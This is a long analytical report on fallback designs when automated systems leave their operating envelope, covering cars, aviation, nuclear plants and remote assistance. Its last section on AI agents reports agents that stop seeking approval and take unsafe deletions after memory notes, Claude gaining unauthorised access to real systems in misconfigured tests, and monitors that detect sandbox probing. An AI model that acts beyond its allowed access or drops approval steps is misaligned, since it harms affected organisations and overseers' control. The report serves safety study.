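The global regulations that the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 deal with this fallback but leave most of the details open. They consist of identical rules under two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the older agreement, countries that apply the rules accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the newer agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual acceptance.

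The version under the older agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

The regulations use the term "mitigated risk condition". AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that a vehicle must enter this condition by itself if a person the system relies on to take over doesn't respond. Under proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the performance requirements determine when a vehicle must enter this condition, but not how it does so or where it stops. The vehicle should come to a complete stop with its parking brake on. Possible stopping places include its lane, the shoulder, somewhere off the highway and the nearest parking space, which cover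 nearly all of the Stanford hierarchy.

This flexibility is defensible because no single stopping place suits every emergency. But it makes the manufacturer's safety case and what happens after approval more important, and the draft's reporting requirements had a gap. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe location, a term the regulation didn't define. They also wouldn't have to report under that heading if the vehicle reached the condition but got into conflicts on the way (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the comment). A regulator that counted only failures to stop would have learned little from the San Francisco crash, because the taxi did stop, both before and after it moved again.

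National and European rules give more detail on how the car gets moving again. Under the EU's regulation, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. In Germany, a remote supervisor can approve a manoeuvre the car suggests or propose another. Switzerland is stricter and allows only a driver who is physically present to move a car that can't move itself. Kröger and Brettin compared these rules and found that none covers what to do when the cause can't be removed and the car is in a dangerous place.

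### Two aircraft, one rule

Stopping is only the simplest fixed response. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft to calculate how soon they might collide. At cruising height, about 35 seconds before the closest approach, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate first, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

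Pilots are supposed to respond within 5 seconds and climb or descend at about 1,500 feet per minute. If two aircraft start at the same height and one climbs while the other descends, each moves roughly 700 feet vertically in the remaining 30 seconds, so they pass about 1,400 feet apart. If both descend at the same rate, they remain level with each other.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction, but the Tupolev's crew heard the controller repeat his and kept descending.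 The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

The controller's instruction was reasonable, since the Tupolev would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The TCAS instructions would also have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed them. The German investigators found that the international rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. A year and a half earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in the same way, and the violent manoeuvres injured about 100 people.

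In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, this rule is valuable partly because everyone follows it. If one crew departs from it, however good their judgement, they make the other crew's correct response dangerous.

The rule has exceptions, which people also decided in advance. Stall and terrain warnings take priority over TCAS, and TCAS doesn't instruct an aircraft close to the ground to descend. Later software is also better at detecting that one aircraft is moving the wrong way and reversing the instruction to the other. That would have helped at Überlingen, but the second crew must still obey a system that has just changed its instruction.

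### Pulling up

The F-16's ground-collision system, which rescued the unconscious student pilot in 2016, works without anyone's cooperation. Its makers and the US Air Force credit it with saving about a dozen F-16s and their pilots since it entered service in 2014. The count is uncertain because some of the pilots might have recovered in time, but several were unconscious and would almost certainly have crashed.

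A single manoeuvre works so well because conditions are unusually favourable. The ground doesn't move or react, a digital map gives its height, and a fighter has enough power that rolling level and pulling up nearly always takes it away from danger. A light aircraft in a mountain valley might not be able to climb over the ridge ahead. The version that NASA developed for small aircraft and drones therefore compares turning left, turning right and climbing straight ahead, and waits to act until the last workable option is about to stop working.

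The F-16's designers also had to rank their aims. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and then prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots fly low on purpose in combat, and a system that took control during an attack run could kill them.

### Acting before the diagnosis

Nuclear operators have to manage emergencies that last for hours and may have many causes. Until 1979, their emergency procedures were mostly event-based. Operators worked out what had happened, such as a broken steam pipe, and then followed the procedure for that event.

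At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light led the operators to think the valve had closed. Another instrument appeared to show plenty of water, because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water towards it. The operators misdiagnosed the event. They had learned not to let the system fill up completely, so they cut back the emergency water supply, which made the accident worse, and about half the core melted.

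American plants then adopted symptom-based procedures, under which operators protect a few essential functions whatever caused the problem. The version for Westinghouse reactors lists six, beginning with keeping the chain reaction shut down and keeping the core cool. The crew checks them in order against measured values. If one is in serious danger, the crew stops what it is doing to restore it.

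Operators can respond correctly to a symptom without diagnosing its cause. At 155 bar, a typical operating pressure for a pressurised water reactor, water boils at 345 °C, so water at 285 °C is well below boiling. At 70 bar it boils at 286 °C, and the same water is about to turn to steam. An operator who sees 285 °C and 70 bar should keep adding water, whether the pressure fell because of a stuck valve, a cracked pipe or something nobody has thought of. If the operators at Three Mile Island had followed this rule, they would have kept the emergency water supply running.

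This kind of response is the best answer in engineering practice to Koopman's long tail of surprises. Designers can't list 100,000 causes, but if nearly all of them endanger the core through a handful of physical quantities, a rule based on those quantities covers causes that nobody foresaw. Driving seems to offer fewer such quantities. Distance to the nearest object is useful because a car can brake without identifying the object as a dog or a suitcase, but no reading shows that an object under the car is a person.

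The procedures haven't removed judgement from the control room either. In a 1994 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis found that crews in complicated simulated emergencies still had to form their own picture of what was happening, partly to tell whether the procedure was achieving its purpose. Operators also have to be able to see the symptoms they are meant to act on. At Fukushima the flood disabled the instruments in some control rooms, and workers carried in car batteries to power a few gauges.

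### Why decide beforehand?

The F-16 system has about 1.5 seconds to act, which is too little for a discussion. TCAS gives pilots longer, but the Tupolev's crew spent part of that time dealing with conflicting instructions that a clear rule would have resolved. Emergencies this short often leave no time for judgement, so it is fairer to compare a fixed response with a startled human who has several seconds than with an ideal human.

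Fixed responses are also predictable. Other pilots can rely on them, engineers can test them thousands of times, and a correction can reach every machine, as it did with Cruise's 950 cars. But machines that respond the same way can also make the same mistake, as when seven Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on the same day.

People who might be harmed by a response can also examine it before anyone uses it, as pilots and controllers could with the TCAS rule. But this advantage is still mostly theoretical for cars. The public can't examine a manufacturer's rule for choosing between the lane and the shoulder if the rule isn't in the regulation and the manufacturer doesn't publish it.

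### Fallbacks have envelopes too

Even a good fixed response is safe only under certain conditions. In December 1969 an express train caught fire in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 km long. The rules required the crew to stop at once, but they drove out of the tunnel first. The fire was put out and nobody died, yet the railway disciplined the crew. In November 1972 another express caught fire in the same tunnel. Its crew stopped, as the rules required, and 30 people died. The railway then ran fire tests and changed the rule, so a burning train now keeps going until it is out of the tunnel.

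The new rule is better, but it works only if the train can still move. A train that can't move needs another response, perhaps evacuation on foot, which works only if the passengers can walk and the smoke is thin enough. This is the regress objection to premise 4. The response designed for the edge of the operating envelope has an envelope of its own, and at its edge the question of what the system should do arises again.

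Supporters of fixed responses can reply that the regress never quite ends but soon matters little, because each level may be rarer than the one before. Suppose a fleet makes 26 million trips a year, about as many as Waymo's, and leaves its envelope on 1 trip in 10,000, or 2,600 times a year. If pulling over is unsuitable in 1 percent of those cases, 26 are left. If stopping in the lane is unsuitable in 1 percent of the 26, a case that neither response can handle comes up about once every four years.

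The 1 percent rate has to hold for the atypical cases that reach each level. A storm that floods the road may also flood the shoulder and delay the recovery crew. If each response is unsuitable in 20 percent of the cases that reach it, 520 cases a year get past the first and 104 get past both, or two a week. At Fukushima, the earthquake that cut the power lines also caused the tsunami that flooded the plant's backup generators.

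Each level can also be simpler than the last, which makes it easier to verify. Runtime assurance uses a simple backup controller for this reason. Pulling over requires cameras, steering, brakes and a clear path, while stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes, so it will often still work when pulling over doesn't. But a simpler response usually uses less information about the surroundings, so the system is less able to detect when that response is wrong. For example, a car can brake to a halt extremely reliably, but it may do so on a level crossing.

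Whether fixed fallback responses are enough depends mostly on whether the last one leads to a state that is safe without further action. A train standing on level, open track, with its hand brakes on and no fire, is in such a state. An aircraft over the ocean or a reactor full of hot fuel has no such state nearby, so designers have to add more levels of response and make them as different from one another as they can. After Fukushima, American nuclear plants bought portable pumps and generators, stored them away from the reactors, and fitted connections so that crews could use them in emergencies nobody had specifically planned for. This equipment makes a meltdown less likely, but someone still has to decide where to connect it.

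Cars are in between. A parked car is about as safe as a stopped train, but it has to reach the parking space first, and Kröger and Brettin warn that it may get stuck on the way. Staying in a motorway lane and moving with damaged steering may both be unacceptable, in which case a remote operator has to choose between them. Kröger and Brettin suggest narrowing the operational design domain so that a car drives only where it could also stop with acceptable risk, even if it is able to drive elsewhere. This would work, but it takes the designers back to premise 2 and the drawbacks of keeping away from the boundary. For example, if the only road to an airport runs through a long tunnel with no shoulder, robotaxis either can't serve the airport or will occasionally stop in the tunnel.

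## A human as the fallback

Premise 4 of the avoidance argument also allows the fallback to be a person. A driver can take back the wheel, a pilot can fly by hand, and a remote helper can tell a stranded car which way to go. In theory, this divides the work sensibly, with the machine doing the routine work and someone with judgement dealing with the exceptions.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the arrangement often works badly. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where an operator watches an automatic process and steps in when it goes wrong. Her argument has five steps:

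1. Designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate as much of the job as they can.
2. They leave the operator the tasks that they can't work out how to automate, such as dealing with abnormal conditions.
3. The operator no longer does the easy parts of the job, and so loses the practice that kept up the skills for the hard parts.
4. When the automation hands over, something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.
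5. The operator therefore faces the hardest part of the job with less skill than someone who had been doing all of it.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

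The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm has to act before gaining that understanding.

Asking operators to watch more carefully is unrealistic. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller may keep the level normal by opening the inlet valve further and further, and the operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open.

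Better automation makes the problem worse because drivers get less practice at taking over. Suppose a car hands over to its driver on 1 trip in 10,000. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year will take over about once in ten years. If handovers become ten times rarer, most drivers who have to take over will be doing it for the first time. Evidence that a system seldom leaves its operating envelope therefore supports premise 3 but weakens the human part of premise 4.

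Bainbridge thought that people could still be the fallback for some failures. She thought that a process should shut itself down if this is simple and cheap. A failure that can become dangerous within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Operators can handle slower failures, and can keep up their skills by controlling the plant by hand for part of each shift or by practising on a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

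### Drivers taking back the wheel

Some cars drive themselves on motorways but expect the driver to take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The times are skewed, so some drivers take much longer than the average. Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, which may be too short, but drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

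Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control, even when nothing is urgent. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of Southampton University found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. At 110 km/h, a car would travel 58 m during the fastest response and 785 m during the slowest.

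Drivers also need time to drive well again after they take back the controls. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulator study that returned control to drivers either at regular intervals or after they had looked away from the road for some time. At 70 mph, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, according to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*. By then they had travelled more than a kilometre. In another experiment, described in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7.

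Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested a harder case. Their simulated car followed another at 110 km/h while the driver read a text on a side screen for about six minutes. The text stopped, and 2 seconds later the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead. The car signalled the driver to take over. Two faster vehicles were coming up in the left lane, and the first would enter the driver's blind spot within 3 seconds.

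Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 hit something, usually the first of the faster vehicles. Of the other 63, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both vehicles pass, and 22 merged between them. Drivers who avoided a crash remembered the surrounding traffic better. The researchers chose a scenario that had divided drivers roughly in half in an earlier study, so the 44 percent crash rate doesn't apply to handovers in general.

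Braking alone would have been enough to stop in time. At 110 km/h, a car travels 244 m in 8 seconds. A driver who brakes after 2.72 seconds at 8 m/s², the hard stop used in earlier examples, needs about 142 m to stop. Many drivers crashed because they tried to change lanes without knowing what was beside them. A car that braked by itself would have done better than they did, although it would have ended up stationary in a lane of a fast road.

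Real cars may give less warning than the simulated one. In tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles drifting out of their lanes issued a takeover request about half a second before crossing the line, almost certainly too late for a driver who relied on it.

### Two flights in 2009

Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, and usually more time to respond. Two Airbus accidents from the same year are often cited in the argument about whether pilots make a good fallback, one for and one against.

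On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night at 35,000 feet, with its captain resting, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to a control law without the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

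The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. At one point the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it and silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, not knowing what had happened. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

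The accident closely matches Bainbridge's argument. The French investigators found that the co-pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. One fault had also removed both the autopilot and the stall protection when the crew most needed help. But other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and kept control, so the accident doesn't prove that pilots are a hopeless fallback. It isn't a clear case for judgement either, because a fixed response, holding a known nose angle and engine thrust, would have kept the aircraft flying.

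On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls. An air traffic controller offered him runways at LaGuardia and at Teterboro in New Jersey. He decided he could reach neither airport and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

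The crew of US Airways Flight 1549 had no rule for where to land after losing both engines. Their checklist for that failure was written for a much higher altitude, and they had no time to finish it. In later simulations, pilots who turned back immediately sometimes reached a runway. Another pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the situation and decide, and crashed. US investigators concluded that landing on the Hudson River had offered the best chance of survival.

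Automation helped too. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit early, which kept the electrical supply and the full envelope protection working, so he could pull the stick back without stalling. But the protection also reduced the aircraft's response to his last commands to raise the nose, and he has argued that it hit the water harder as a result.

Flight 1549 is good evidence that human judgement can save lives at the edge of the operating envelope, but weaker evidence for relying on a person who has not been paying attention to take over. Sullenberger had almost 20,000 hours of flying experience, it was daylight, the fault was obvious, and he had been attending to the aircraft since take-off. A driver who has been reading for six minutes is more like the captain of Flight 447, who returned to the cockpit after the emergency had begun.

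### Helpers at a distance

Remote assistance solves part of Bainbridge's problem. One person can help many cars, so even if each car rarely needs help, the helper gets plenty of practice. Remote assistance also costs much less than putting a driver in every vehicle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

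When a car's software can't resolve a situation with enough confidence, it sends a question to an agent, who answers it or suggests a path that the car may reject. The agent doesn't watch or drive the car, and moves on to another car afterwards. Agents therefore start each task without the up-to-date understanding of the situation that Bainbridge's plant operators took up to half an hour to build.

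Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven self-driving vehicle companies about their remote helpers. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026), found average one-way connection delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's average delay was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

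For advice, the delay in the connection matters less than the wait for an answer. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 m during a 250-millisecond delay and 69 m during a 5-second wait. Waymo told Markey that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that it doesn't design these requests to help avoid collisions. In the same set of letters, Aurora (2026) wrote that if nobody answers one of its driverless trucks, the truck will fall back on a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway.

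All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles ask for help. In its letter, Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it reveals little, because the cars resolve the vast majority of questions before an agent answers. May Mobility replied that companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. Both points have some merit, but without the figures nobody outside the companies can tell how close the agents are to their limit on an ordinary day.

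A helper can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

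The car had behaved correctly until it asked the agent for help. Every company had assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and he reasonably says in his report that this case casts doubt on the claim. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer to a question it couldn't answer itself. Markey also criticises Waymo for using overseas agents without US driving licences, but this agent was in Michigan.

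### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's rule for dark traffic signals was to treat the junction as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and would wait for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at junctions on streets that were already congested. Waymo had been returning cars to its depot since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended its service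 and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that count as needing outside help under the commission's definition. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops were not at dark signals but resulted from ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour. Waymo's earlier *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

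In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city told the commission how its services were affected. It identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, a step that stops new trips but doesn't remove vehicles already on the streets.

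Three of the incidents affected the fire department:

- A Waymo car blocked the way to the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it so that more crews could get through.
- A disabled car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire engine going to a fire near Grant Avenue, while a dispatcher waited on hold with Waymo.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city said its records probably missed many cases because staff were busy with the emergency. But it also said it couldn't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

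The 96 percent figure is reassuring about the cars, but it raises concerns about using people as the fallback. Few of the cars were unable to move, and most of those waiting for confirmation just needed someone to say yes. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller. The precaution made sense for one car at one broken signal, but it helped to block streets when hundreds of cars requested confirmation on the same evening.

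Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. One decision by a person can then replace many confirmations, though an error in it would affect every car in the region. At a city hearing in March 2026, summarised by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised and described better training for its hotline staff and a system for prioritising urgent problems. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

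### When the cars all ask at once

A simple calculation shows how a queue like this can form, though most of its figures are assumptions because Waymo hasn't published the real ones. Suppose all 829 cars are in the area at once, each needs a confirmation after every 8 minutes of driving, and all 70 agents are free to help, taking one minute per answer. The cars then make about 104 requests a minute (829/8), but the agents can answer only 70.

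The queue therefore grows by 34 cars in the first minute. Because a waiting car sends no new questions, the queue levels off when about 560 cars are driving, 70 are getting an answer and 199 are waiting. Each car then waits nearly 3 minutes for an agent to become free, and the answer takes another minute.

The backlog depends heavily on how long each answer takes. If each took 10 seconds, which is closer to what Waymo reports for normal conditions, 70 agents could give 420 answers a minute and there would be no backlog. So on the actual evening, answers must have taken longer than usual, fewer agents must have been available, or the cars must have asked more often than in the example. Waymo lets agents answer only the kinds of request they are certified for, and some agents would have been helping cars in other cities.

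Seventy agents could still be a sensible number for an ordinary day. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour, at random moments, and answers again take one minute. On average 50 agents are busy, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7, so more than 70 requests need attention at once only about 0.3 percent of the time.

If the same number of requests arrives in groups of ten, because ten cars meet the same closed road or dead signals, the average is still 50, but the standard deviation rises to √(50 × 10), or about 22. More than 70 requests now need attention 13 percent of the time, and the company would need about 120 agents to be as reliable as before. When requests are independent, one car usually needs no help while another does, so the fluctuations partly cancel out. This doesn't happen among cars that all need help for the same reason.

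*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies a system that creates tasks in batches by design. When a car is unsure, a computer simulates many possible futures and sends them to different people at the same moment. In ordinary queues, fluctuations in workload become proportionally smaller as the operation grows. The paper proves that if the batches grow along with the staff, the fluctuations stay proportionally large, with workload rising suddenly and falling gradually. It still finds that remote centres would need substantially fewer people than a fleet with a safety driver in every car.

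A company can prepare for surges by keeping spare agents, but they would have little to do on most days. It can also limit the number of cars on the road to what its agents can support, and Zoox told Markey that it reduces robotaxi availability when necessary. Managing the queue better would also help. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some of the stranded cars were blocking others. If car A can't move until car B does, answering A first wastes an agent's time, but a system that treats every car separately won't detect this. Smith also pointed out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, no number of agents could have helped.

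### Who takes the blame

When a fallback fails, people tend to blame the last human who could have acted. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the company and its technology, even if they had little control over it. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where accounts of human error drew attention away from how the systems presented information to their operators.

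Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have put the phone away, but Uber had given her a job that consisted mainly of watching a car drive itself, and Bainbridge had said people can't do that kind of task well for more than about half an hour.

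Remote agents may end up in a similar position. Waymo says in its letter that it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. That is a reasonable response to carelessness, but the NTSB has not yet determined why the agent in Austin said no. The agent was answering a question Waymo had written, using information Waymo's system had supplied, and the car acted on the answer. If the information was misleading, retraining that agent won't stop the next one from giving the same answer.

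## General-purpose AI agents, whose envelope is hard to write down

Cars, aircraft and reactors each do one kind of job. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system and an email account, which it uses step by step to carry out whatever task someone gives it. The same agent may compare insurance policies and repair a company's database.

According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering assumes that a human can take over, that the system behaves predictably enough to test, and that engineers can fully specify its job and surroundings before it starts work. Open-ended tasks make all three assumptions harder to meet. A robotaxi company can state most of its cars' operating envelope in terms of speeds, roads and weather, but an agent's would have to cover every tool, website and instruction it may meet. An agent with 20 tools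 and a 10-step task has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of tools, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

Approving actions one at a time doesn't solve this. Opening a confidential sales report and posting on a public forum may each be harmless, but an agent that does the first and then the second may leak the report, depending on what the post means.

### What serves as an envelope

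In practice, developers limit what an agent can reach and how much it can do. Suppose a company uses one to arrange an employee's trip to a conference:

| Limit | For the trip | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can read the calendar but not the payroll | It misuses something it may read |
| Isolated workspace, or "sandbox" | It runs on a separate machine that can reach only two booking sites | Someone sets up the isolation wrongly |
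| Spending and step limits | It can spend $1,500 and take 200 steps | It spends $1,500 on the wrong flights |
| Approval | A person confirms each purchase | The person is overloaded or doesn't look closely |

The sandbox is Floridi's enveloping applied to software, since the developers build a limited environment in which the agent can work. Guards outside the model can enforce limits on each action. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions two such guards. Progent grants each use of a tool only the access it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

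Reversibility is a useful test because a guard can block a permanent deletion whatever the file was for, much as a reactor operator can add water without knowing which pipe has broken. But sending an email is also irreversible, so a guard that blocked every irreversible action would make an assistant much less useful.

Approval works only if the agent asks for it. When the same researchers gave small agents tasks in which it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the versions they trained learned to ask. Agents can also stop asking because of what they remember. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), researchers had agents do routine clean-up chores in software projects and write notes for later use. After a user told one agent to stop requesting confirmation, it wrote that the user generally disliked being asked, and gave deletions as an example. In later scenarios with much more at stake,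 such notes raised the rate of unsafe actions by the model Sonnet 4.6 from under 1 percent to between 66 and 81 percent. For Opus 4.7, the rate rose to between 35 and 58 percent. The effect carried over from coding to everyday life. A guard outside the model could still require approval, regardless of the agent's notes.

Isolation has failed too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, its AI model, gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the workspace and connected it to the open internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on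 the real internet. The tests no longer had an envelope, and neither the people running them nor the model responded properly. Premise 3 of the avoidance argument rules out this kind of failure.

### Limits that people adjust

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, looked for a way to supervise software that acts too fast for a person to approve every step. He thought a provable envelope, such as Mobileye's rules for cars, was best where engineers know how the whole system behaves. Where they don't, they can borrow the idea of a circuit breaker, which financial markets use to limit how far a price can move. Designers can build one without a model of the market, but it gives much weaker assurance, since traders can still manipulate prices without tripping it.

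Manheim proposed a compromise, the dynamic safety envelope. Software monitors for unusual changes, and people adjust the limits at a speed they can manage. His example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An attacker might send it misleading messages so that it learns to ban innocent users. If a monitor detects that the pattern of messages has changed, the program can stop and wait for a review, or leave the new messages out of its training.

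Suppose the program usually bans 200 accounts a day, and one morning it tries to ban 5,000. A circuit breaker set at 1,000 stops it, whether the cause is an attack on the program or a real wave of propaganda. Under a dynamic envelope, reviewers could check whether the same wave is hitting other websites and, if so, raise the limit for the day. Manheim suggested that a regulator or an industry body, rather than the company running the program, could set the limits. He called the idea a stopgap and knew of no system that used it.

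Anthropic has since built something close to a circuit breaker for its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model aggressively probes its workspace or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Dynamic limits are harder to apply to a general-purpose agent than to Manheim's program, because the monitor needs a normal pattern to compare with. Banning accounts is similar work from day to day, but an agent's work may change completely with the next request.

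### A drone swarm with fixed limits

Some agents control physical machines, and designers can put firm physical limits around them. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for drones that search for missing people. The drones use a language model to interpret clues, because nobody can list in advance what every hat, boot or bicycle might imply. The model is useful but erratic. When given a report that a missing cyclist had been riding a red bike and a picture of a damaged blue one, it labelled the blue bike relevant once and irrelevant once.

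Whatever the language model plans, the drones must stay above a minimum height, within range of their base, out of forbidden areas and above a reserve level of battery charge. Within those limits, further rules determine when the drones can act alone. A small detour to look at a red object in a tree needs no permission. If a plan involves crossing protected airspace to reach a capsized boat, separate AI "advocates" for safety, law and ethics assess it. If they can't agree, a person decides.

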